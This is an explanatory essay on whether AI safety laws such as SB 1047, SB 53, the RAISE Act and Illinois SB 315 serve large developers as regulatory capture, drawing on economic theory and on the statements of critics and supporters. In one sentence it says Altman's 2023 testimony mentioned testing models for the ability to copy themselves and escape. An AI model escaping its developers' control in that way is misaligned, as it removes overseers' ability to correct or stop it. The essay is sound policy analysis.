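# The claim that AI safety rules serve large developers: who makes it, how it unites opponents of regulation, and what the evidence shows

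## What is regulatory capture, and what does the charge against AI safety rules assert?

Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry influences a public rule so that it benefits the industry and harms the public. The term requires both industry influence and public harm, so it doesn't cover a bad rule that no company sought or a good rule that a company persuaded a legislature to pass.

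Since 2023, investors, open-source researchers, politicians and officials have applied the term "regulatory capture" to laws and proposals aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive models. The rules require these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents or, in some proposals, to submit their models to tests. According to the charge, large developers seek such rules and benefit from them, while the rules harm small firms and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. The charge draws on economic theory from the 1970s and 1980s, which makes much more specific claims than the charge does.

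### Stigler's theory

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a good with supply and demand.

Industries demand regulation because the state can coerce people and companies cannot. It can tax the public and hand over the money, keep newcomers out of a trade, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought industries would want all of these, but that keeping newcomers out is often worth more to them than cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices, twice as much as a cash subsidy of equal value to the industry. Refiners still had reason to prefer the quota, since they would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm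 that took up refining. He generalised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

Politicians supply regulation, and they need votes and money to win office. Few consumers learn about an import quota, because it takes only a few dollars a year from each of them and finding out about it would cost more than that. Each producer has a great deal at stake, knows what to ask for and has only a few others to organise with. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents and earns very little gratitude. A small group of producers can therefore offer politicians more than a large, scattered group of consumers can, even when the consumers together lose more than the producers gain.

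Parts of Stigler's article do not fit the AI dispute well. He held that small firms usually have more influence under regulation than in an open market, because politicians consider the number of firms and votes as well as sales. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners received import rights worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. He also expected that the people a rule would harm could weaken, delay or block it if they were few and rich enough to act together. The opponents of AI safety rules include venture capital firms and some of the largest technology companies, which are organised interests. The theory does not clearly predict which side will win when two organised groups fight.

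It is weaker still on how regulation begins. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, accepts that industries do much to shape regulation once it exists, but argues that they have often, "perhaps mainly", resisted its creation, as they did with the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. If AI follows that pattern, a law could pass against the wishes of the large developers and gradually come to favour them. The list of who lobbied for a bill would then be a poor guide to who will influence the office that administers it.

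### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Stigler's model largely leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, who spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations, added them. He had expected companies to complain about costly rules but found that some were afraid of losing them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which provides a public reason for them. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, favour the same laws because they profit when their legal competitors must shut for the day.

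In the AI version, researchers who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The comparison explains how such an alliance could hold together, but not whether the Baptists are right, since Sunday drinking may do real harm even if bootleggers profit from banning Sunday sales. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

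The closing law puts no new burden on the bootlegger, whose trade is already illegal, whereas a frontier developer would have to obey the rules it is accused of wanting. A regulated firm profits only if the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes when this is profitable.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms that follow it. Take a wage agreement that covers a whole industry. Every firm pays the higher wage, but it adds more to the cost of each unit at a small firm that relies on labour than at a dominant firm that relies on machines. The small firms cut their output and the price rises. Suppose the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged. Write Δp for the rise in the price it can then charge, and ΔAC for the rise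 in its own average cost. The agreement is profitable for the dominant firm if

Δp > ΔAC

The price rises more when rivals' marginal costs (the cost of one more unit) go up steeply and when customers cannot easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman mention government regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs, and say that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

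Most AI safety duties are closer to fixed costs than a wage agreement is. Writing a safety plan takes roughly the same effort whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. If the work cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion and 40 per cent at one that earns $5 million. Such a cost can drive small firms out of the market or discourage them from starting. But if the law exempts small firms, only the large developers' costs rise. Much of the argument about AI rules therefore depends on which companies they cover.

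### Two kinds of capture

The firms discussed so far all wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. They contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms weaken, delay or prevent rules that would bind them. One of their examples is pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federally chartered savings institutions, removing those rules without replacing them.

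In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is "probably now considerably more common", because health, safety and environmental rules cut across many industries and so are poor tools for protecting any one industry. This is an informed judgement, not a count.

Both accusations appear in the AI debate. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois safety law in July 2026, he blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This is a charge of corrosive capture, and it needs the same proof as the opposite charge.

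A definition wide enough for both comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy. They count something as regulatory capture when

1. a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and
2. it results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, campaign donations or hiring former officials.

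They add that most commentators on AI governance use the term only for Stigler's version, in which incumbents back strict rules such as licensing to block new entrants. Capture defined this way is always a reason for fewer rules. Under the wider definition, the absence of a law can also result from capture, and most of the experts they interviewed expressed this worry.

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should define the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that the industry had a motive is not enough. Nor is evidence that it benefited, since any rule leaves some people richer and others poorer.

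They illustrate the gap with a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads, because the companies could make use of it. The letter shows that one interested lawyer expected capture. It is not evidence of what the commission later did, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Similarly, an AI executive's testimony in favour of licensing may show what the executive expects from regulation, but it is not evidence of what a regulator would do.

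Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard may leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they think it is far more common to diagnose capture where there is none. *What is regulatory capture?*, a Brookings review of their book, treats the book as a case study in how social science becomes "rhetorical weaponry", in this case for people who blame special interests for corroding public policy.

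### The four links in the charge

Spelled out for AI safety rules, the capture charge has four links:

1. Large developers want the rules and get them.
2. The rules impose costs or conditions that small or open developers cannot meet.
3. Rivals therefore leave the market or stay out of it, and the large developers gain.
4. The public would be better off without the rules.

The best evidence of what large developers want comes from their lobbying filings, letters proposing amendments, and spending for or against a bill's sponsors while the bill can still be changed. The charge is stronger if developers ask for stricter duties that then appear in the law, and weaker if they ask lawmakers to narrow the bill or pay for a campaign to defeat it. General remarks that AI needs regulation should carry little weight either way, because they commit the developers to nothing.

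Endorsements are harder to interpret. A company may back a mild bill to head off a harsher one, or because the bill demands only what the company already does. The New York legislature found in the State Senate's *S. 8828* that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. This is consistent with Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard, but equally consistent with lawmakers copying a practice they thought sensible. The industry is also divided. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audit requirement.

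Determining whether small or open developers can comply requires reading the law and calculating the cost of compliance. A duty that applies to a ten-person company and costs it a large share of its revenue would support the charge. So would a duty that nobody can meet after publishing a model's weights, such as withdrawing the model from every user. Exemptions are evidence against the charge, and the New York and Illinois laws apply their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

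Smaller companies may still be affected despite an exemption. These laws also use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold stays fixed as computation gets cheaper, so more companies may cross it over time, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) points out. Large developers might also pass their compliance costs on to start-ups that buy access to their models.

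Testing whether a rule drives rivals out or keeps them out requires comparing the number of new developers, or of open-weight releases, before and after the rule takes effect, or between places with and without it. A drop only in places with the rule would be good evidence for the charge, and steady entry would be good evidence against it. But training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies could attempt it under any law, so a market that was already concentrated and stays that way is not evidence about the rule's effect. For the charge to hold, the large developers must also gain profit or market share after paying their own compliance costs, because that gain is their alleged motive. There is little direct evidence on these points because the New York and Illinois laws impose no duties before January 2027, and both sides rely on comparisons with other industries.

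Whether the public would be better off without the rules is a separate matter again, and one that talk of capture tends to skip. Moss and Carpenter put it as a sum. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its ordinary costs and C the loss that industry influence adds. If

B − K − C > 0

the rule still does more good than harm, and capture is weak. If the result is below zero, capture is strong. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 remains worth having after a loss of 30 to capture, and becomes worse than nothing after a loss of 70. Only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule outright, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare. Weak capture calls for amendment.

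For AI rules, estimates of B depend on how serious people think catastrophic risk is. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will put B near zero, so even slight capture makes the rule harmful. People who take the risk seriously can accept that large developers wrote half the bill and still want it passed. Evidence about lobbying cannot settle this disagreement, because it bears on C and hardly at all on B.

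One link can also fail without the others, which leaves a different complaint. If a rule hurts small firms but the large developers fought it, the rule is badly drafted rather than captured. If large developers obtained a rule that excludes no one, they had influence but did not create a barrier. The full charge, including its conclusion that the rules should go, requires all four links.

### The rules in dispute

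The American argument has centred on state laws. Congress had still passed nothing comparable when Illinois acted in July 2026. The laws in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble one another. California's came first, and New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to follow California's in many respects, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits.

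All three face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

| Rule | Main demand on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety testing and safeguards for the most expensive models, including a means of shutting them down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
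| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and annual independent audits | Signed 6 July 2026; a few duties start on 1 January 2027, most on 1 January 2028 |
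| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | Duties in force since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US proposals of 2026 for mandatory testing | Tests of frontier models as a legal duty | Proposals; no comparable federal law when Illinois acted in July 2026 |

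## Who makes the charge, and how has it changed since 2023?

Critics were already making the capture charge in 2023, before any of the state laws existed, in response to the idea of a federal licence for the most capable models. Some alleged that large developers act in bad faith, exaggerating the dangers of AI or exploiting other people's fears to get rules that protect them. Others alleged only that the rules favour large developers, even if everyone who supports them is sincere. The first charge needs evidence about motives, while the second needs evidence about how a rule affects competition.

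### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results.

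Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models should require a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though regulators would have to move it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which might cover a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers from licensing, but he thought they would still need some rules because smaller models can also do great harm. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the risks of creating an agency, Altman warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

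Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who supported regulation, was the first person at the hearing to say "regulatory capture." He wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, but feared rules that would only keep small companies out. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Neither accused Altman of bad faith, and Marcus vouched for his sincerity. The established companies disagreed with one another. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

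Altman's testimony is good evidence that the head of a leading developer wanted a strict rule, or at least was willing to ask for one in public, but it does little to show that he wanted the rule to fall on small firms. One exchange does fit the charge. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to be able to build the best models, Altman saw benefits as well as danger, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. An agency that reasoned this way might come to accept a concentrated market.

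OpenAI would also have had little new work to do. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its newest model, and had brought in outside experts to look for problems. Compulsory testing might therefore have resembled Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard. But OpenAI would also have run such tests if it simply thought they were useful.

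### The Google memo

Critics could already point to a possible motive. Twelve days before the hearing, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, in which a Google employee argued that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer.

Sernau based his case on what happened after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early March 2023. Outsiders began to adapt it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. An adaptation cost about $100 and usually took less than a day. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if they could get a free,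 unrestricted one of similar quality.

Sernau did not mention regulation. He wanted Google to publish some of its smaller models and lead the open-source community, as it had done with Android and Chrome. The memo therefore shows that one engineer saw a competitive threat and wanted to respond by sharing models rather than by restricting competitors. Patel and Ahmad stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The threat also depended more on large companies than it sounded, because most of the cheap models he described started from weights that Meta had produced.

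### Andreessen's bootleggers

Three weeks after the hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen turned the worry about capture into an accusation. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay on the website of his venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists but took its example from national Prohibition in the 1920s. In the essay, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open source.

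Andreessen alleged both bad faith and a bad effect. He called the bootleggers "cynical operators" and said that anyone who took a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI was probably a bootlegger too. That stretches Yandle's theory a good deal, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, whereas a safety researcher's grant depends on public or philanthropic concern and may continue whether or not Congress passes anything. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links about people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford University project that had reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern.

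Andreessen cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, as evidence of regulation's bad effect. He wrote that campaigners had wanted to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail, but that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Their growth does not show who shaped the law, or whether they would have grown even faster without it.

Andreessen criticized the general demand for new AI restrictions and did not name a bill. He proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the bootlegger comparison that July on a podcast his firm sponsored.

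### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a more careful case the same month. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, which recommended safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce those standards, possibly by licensing the models' deployment and even their development. He also objected to the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act because he feared it might effectively ban open-source foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built.

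Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that users of a general-purpose model will do no harm with it, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to keep the models themselves from the public and allow only a restricted service. The developer's employees will still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead will grow. Everyone else who wants power must then steal a model, spend perhaps $100 million to train one, or get a job at one of the few organisations that have one. Howard thought this imbalance could end in violence. He also expected a licensing board to be an easy route to regulatory capture, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

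Howard, unlike Andreessen, could make his case without dismissing the danger. He wrote that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, licensing might lead to some capture of a valuable market, which would be a shame but tolerable. He was more worried about licensing if AI becomes extremely powerful. In terms of Moss and Carpenter's sum, he accepted that the dangers might be very large and argued that licensing would make them worse.

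He mostly alleged a bad effect rather than bad motives. He pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google, but he saw no contradiction in executives warning about AI while building it, since they had explained that they needed the best models to study the risks.

Howard's argument is weakest where it assumes that developers would have to guarantee their models can't be misused. The white paper said only that it "may be prudent" not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe, and a regulator could ask for reasonable precautions without demanding proof that misuse is impossible. Developers can also keep their models closed without any law, so licensing would deepen an existing concentration of power. Howard's objection is strongest where a regulator can refuse permission to build or publish a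 model. He objected much less to disclosure. He praised the parts of the AI Act that required it, and suggested that developers might have to publish information about how they built and trained their models.

### Ng, LeCun and the autumn of 2023

By October 2023 prominent scientists were also alleging bad faith. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made the charge to the *Australian Financial Review*. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider also reported his view that the largest companies hoped the idea of extinction would lead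 to strict regulation.

Ng's charge covers motive and effect, but in these remarks he did not name a company or a bill. In posts on X at the end of October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. He told researchers who warned of catastrophe that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research and development in AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a statement in May that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that they were willing to promote the fear in public, but neither Ng nor LeCun offered direct evidence that they did not believe it.

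President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the day Ng's remarks appeared, giving critics an actual rule to attack. Ala Shaabana, a co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which works on open AI, told LinuxInsider that the order looked like "Big Tech trying to close the door behind them". He said companies would have to report the training of a model and get the government's approval, and that only companies like Meta, OpenAI and Google would get through the process. He overstated the order, which required reports on training and test results for models above a very high compute threshold but did not make developers wait for permission. In the same article, Aswin Prabhakar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said large firms can absorb the cost of strict rules more easily, but he did not accuse them of seeking that advantage. He said lawmakers could respond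 with exceptions for open-source models.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, published one of the early replies that week, *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023), and argued in its subtitle that not every safety rule represents "regulatory capture". Platformer had already described the executive order as gentle and on the industry's own terms, but then found that many people in the industry and in universities thought the opposite. They considered the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations arbitrary, and wanted governments to punish misuse and strengthen defences while leaving the technology widely available. Platformer compared their position to letting anyone buy a hammer and prosecuting people who commit assault with one.

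Platformer was writing during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where most of the major American developers signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. Meta signed too, although it was the large company most committed to open models. Because nobody could enforce the agreement, it did not keep competitors out of the market. If companies had captured policy by then, they did it by keeping policy voluntary.

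### The true purpose of regulation

In a 2024 op-ed for The Wall Street Journal, two members of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that although the public argument for regulating AI was safety, "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". They were attacking the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had announced that April to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. None of the board's 22 members represented a start-up, and the smallest organisation on it was worth around $1 billion. The two writers called the excluded companies "little tech".

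Part of their evidence was historical. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Microsoft executives questioned the security of Linux, the open-source operating system that competed with Windows, and Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux a cancer. The authors also argued that large companies can tolerate and even use open models because the legal duties will begin only when an open model becomes good enough to compete. This is a stronger objection to thresholds than a complaint about paperwork, since it applies even if a law exempts every small project when it passes.

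The op-ed claims more than its evidence supports. The board's membership is evidence that large companies had access to officials, and access is a common means of capture. But the board could only give advice, so it imposed no burden on anyone. The op-ed inferred the purpose of regulation from who might gain by it and from what Microsoft had done two decades earlier. Within months, critics made the same accusation against California's SB 1047, a more substantial target because it would have required safeguards as well as reports.

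### The charge enters government

J. D. Vance brought the argument into the White House. As vice-president, he told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also said that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies. Vance was speaking about regulation in general, and Europe's in particular, and he implied bad faith without quite alleging it. Taken literally, his question is sensible to ask of any company that wants a rule or wants to be free of one.

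By then OpenAI was becoming a less useful example for critics. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 with his appearance two years before, when he had asked for an agency to license and audit models. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Anthropic, meanwhile, kept supporting new legal duties for frontier developers, and critics turned the accusation on it.

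On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also claimed that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

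He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it, Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The essay is evidence that Clark spreads alarm, but it doesn't show that he does so to hurt competitors.

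Sacks's post did not name a law, but The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025) traces the dispute to California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. SB 53 requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers. Unlike Altman's proposal, it does not let any official decide whether a company may train or release a model, so the same charge of "capture" was now directed at a much milder rule.

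Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". This weakens the theory that large developers as a group want such laws, though a company can benefit from a rule it did not campaign for. Sacks's claim about the states is harder to defend. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators in a single year, and support for one Californian bill cannot explain most of them.

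Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder. He would have preferred a single federal standard. On X he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and he compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also hoped such rules would prevent the kind of restrictive reaction he thought had hit nuclear power. Clark thus openly gave a self-interested reason for backing a mild law, but it does not depend on shutting anyone out.

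Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week after Sacks's post. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption is directly relevant to whether small firms have to pay to comply. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want more start-ups that buy access to its model, Claude, and fewer that train competing models.

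### A version without villains, and the return of licensing

Some critics have since dropped the accusation of bad faith but kept the rest of the charge. The R Street Institute considers many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and thinks it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It argues that their warnings still give political cover to companies that want protection. Lawmakers know little about a complicated new technology, so they depend on the industry's experts, who can help define which developers a law covers. On this account, companies have an incentive to seek protection because competition is fierce. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and the technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

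These figures give established firms a reason to want barriers to entry, but they also show that nobody has yet closed the market to new competitors. The institute would rather leave governance to private standard-setters and insurers, citing the Partnership on AI as an existing example. Large technology companies founded that body, so private governance may also let incumbents write the rules.

In 2026 the dispute returned to something close to licensing, with proposals to make testing frontier models a legal duty. If a developer may not release a model until it passes, the test works much like the licence Altman described in 2023, and Howard's objection applies to it far better than to a disclosure law. Sacks and Amodei were at odds again by September. Not every earlier critic, however, treated each new federal measure as capture. After the White House issued an executive order with guidance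 for companies that build frontier models, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter in the newsletter of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, still complained of years of lobbying for "regulatory capture". But it judged the order, after what it called "a close call", a reasonable compromise between AI development and security.

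## How does the charge bring together opponents who disagree on much else?

The campaign against California's SB 1047 made the largest use of the capture charge so far. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. After amendment, it applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks, take precautions against them and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. Both chambers passed the bill easily. By then Google, hundreds of start-up founders and engineers, Mozilla, free-market think tanks and eight Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

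These opponents wanted different things from AI policy, but most of them could make some form of the capture charge. Making it means siding with small firms, which appeals to both critics of corporate power and start-up investors. A trade association that receives money from Google can make it too, because the charge is about someone else's interests.

### What each partner wanted

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the accusation most bluntly, calling the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in an interview on the firm's website, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He pointed out that nobody had settled what counts towards a training cost of $100 million, which might include data, salaries or earlier training runs. He expected companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape the answer. This is a plausible route to capture, but Midha gave no evidence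 that any large company had asked for the bill. He proposed "zero liability at the model layer", which would free both Google and start-ups from responsibility for misuse of their models.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, had a more direct interest in start-ups, and about half of those it supported were working on AI. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, had previously campaigned against Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator's Lowe Fights for 'Little Tech' After Google Battle* (2024), but he was on the same side as Google on SB 1047.

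Supporters of open models feared that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to answer for what strangers did with them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shared this fear but also wanted AI regulation, as its president, Mark Surman, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. He worried about universities and non-profits, and also about Meta. Meta and IBM had launched the AI Alliance, which supported open models and also opposed the bill, SB 1047. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the Alliance cited the million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 as an example of its members' contributions. The open-source cause therefore included one of the world's largest technology companies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was less hostile to the bill. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Fortune (2024) that the bill's aim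 of making developers more accountable matched the company's earlier positions, though he objected to how it was written.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), a Fortune op-ed, that the bill would hurt the public sector, academia and "little tech", which were already behind the technology giants. She thought students and researchers would lose access to open models, and she wanted much more public investment in AI. Li called the bill well-meaning and did not accuse anyone of seeking an advantage.

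Free-market groups objected on principle. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* opened by criticizing the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer must show a product is safe before releasing it. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative group that works with state legislators, raised concerns about American leadership, open models and liability.

The members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, started from almost the opposite position. They had helped write federal AI law and wanted Congress to write more. In their letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill, and warned of "cementing into place the existing dominance" of large AI companies. They still liked several parts of the bill, including whistleblower protections, public reporting and CalCompute,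 a proposed public computing cluster for researchers.

### Where their aims conflicted

Nearly all the opponents agreed that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. That position left open which uses to regulate and how strictly. Li complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and the House Democrats wanted action on disinformation and sexual deepfakes. Midha wanted the government to pursue malicious users and otherwise to speed up open-source development. Because the opponents only had to stop the bill, they did not have to choose between these programmes.

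Some of the objections contradicted one another. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, told a state senate committee in March that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by giving special treatment to "derivative" models, those built on an existing model. It argued that a newcomer training a model from scratch would face heavier duties than a company adapting an incumbent's model. In August Andreessen Horowitz complained in a letter to Wiener (a16z, 2024) that derivatives got too little protection, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The legislature had amended the bill in between, but that does not reconcile the two positions, since Chamber of Progress wanted derivative models favoured less and Andreessen Horowitz wanted them favoured more.

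Another joint letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), has an odder mix of signatories, including Chamber of Progress and two free-market groups, R Street and TechFreedom. One of its complaints is that legislators had reduced CalCompute, a public programme, to a feasibility study.

Supporters of SB 1047 usually answered the capture charge by saying that only a few major firms would have to comply. Congresswomen Lofgren and Eshoo replied that these few firms might then influence the regulator to protect their power. The concern has some merit, since an agency that deals with five companies will hear mostly from those five. But it leaves a legislator with no safe choice, because a rule that covers small firms burdens them, while exempting them leaves the regulator dealing only with large firms. The objection is more useful as advice about designing an agency than as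 a reason to reject a particular bill. Wiener had already amended SB 1047 to reserve a seat on the oversight board for someone from the open-source community.

### Who spoke for the small firms

Y Combinator described its letter against SB 1047 as "grassroots". Lowe said it had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours and was the voice of Little Tech in California, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which gave voters a form letter to send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* noted that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the large developers that the bill would supposedly protect.

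The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) listed start-ups, small businesses, researchers and academics as those whose interests were at stake in SB 1047, "as opposed to the interests of Big Tech". Its signatories included the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association. Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, also had ties to large technology companies. Its initial backers included Amazon, Google and Facebook, although its founder, the former Google policy executive Adam Kovacevich, told Axios for *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) that they had no vote on its policies. Its web page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* nevertheless quoted a group called Freedom with AI, which described the bill as "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps".

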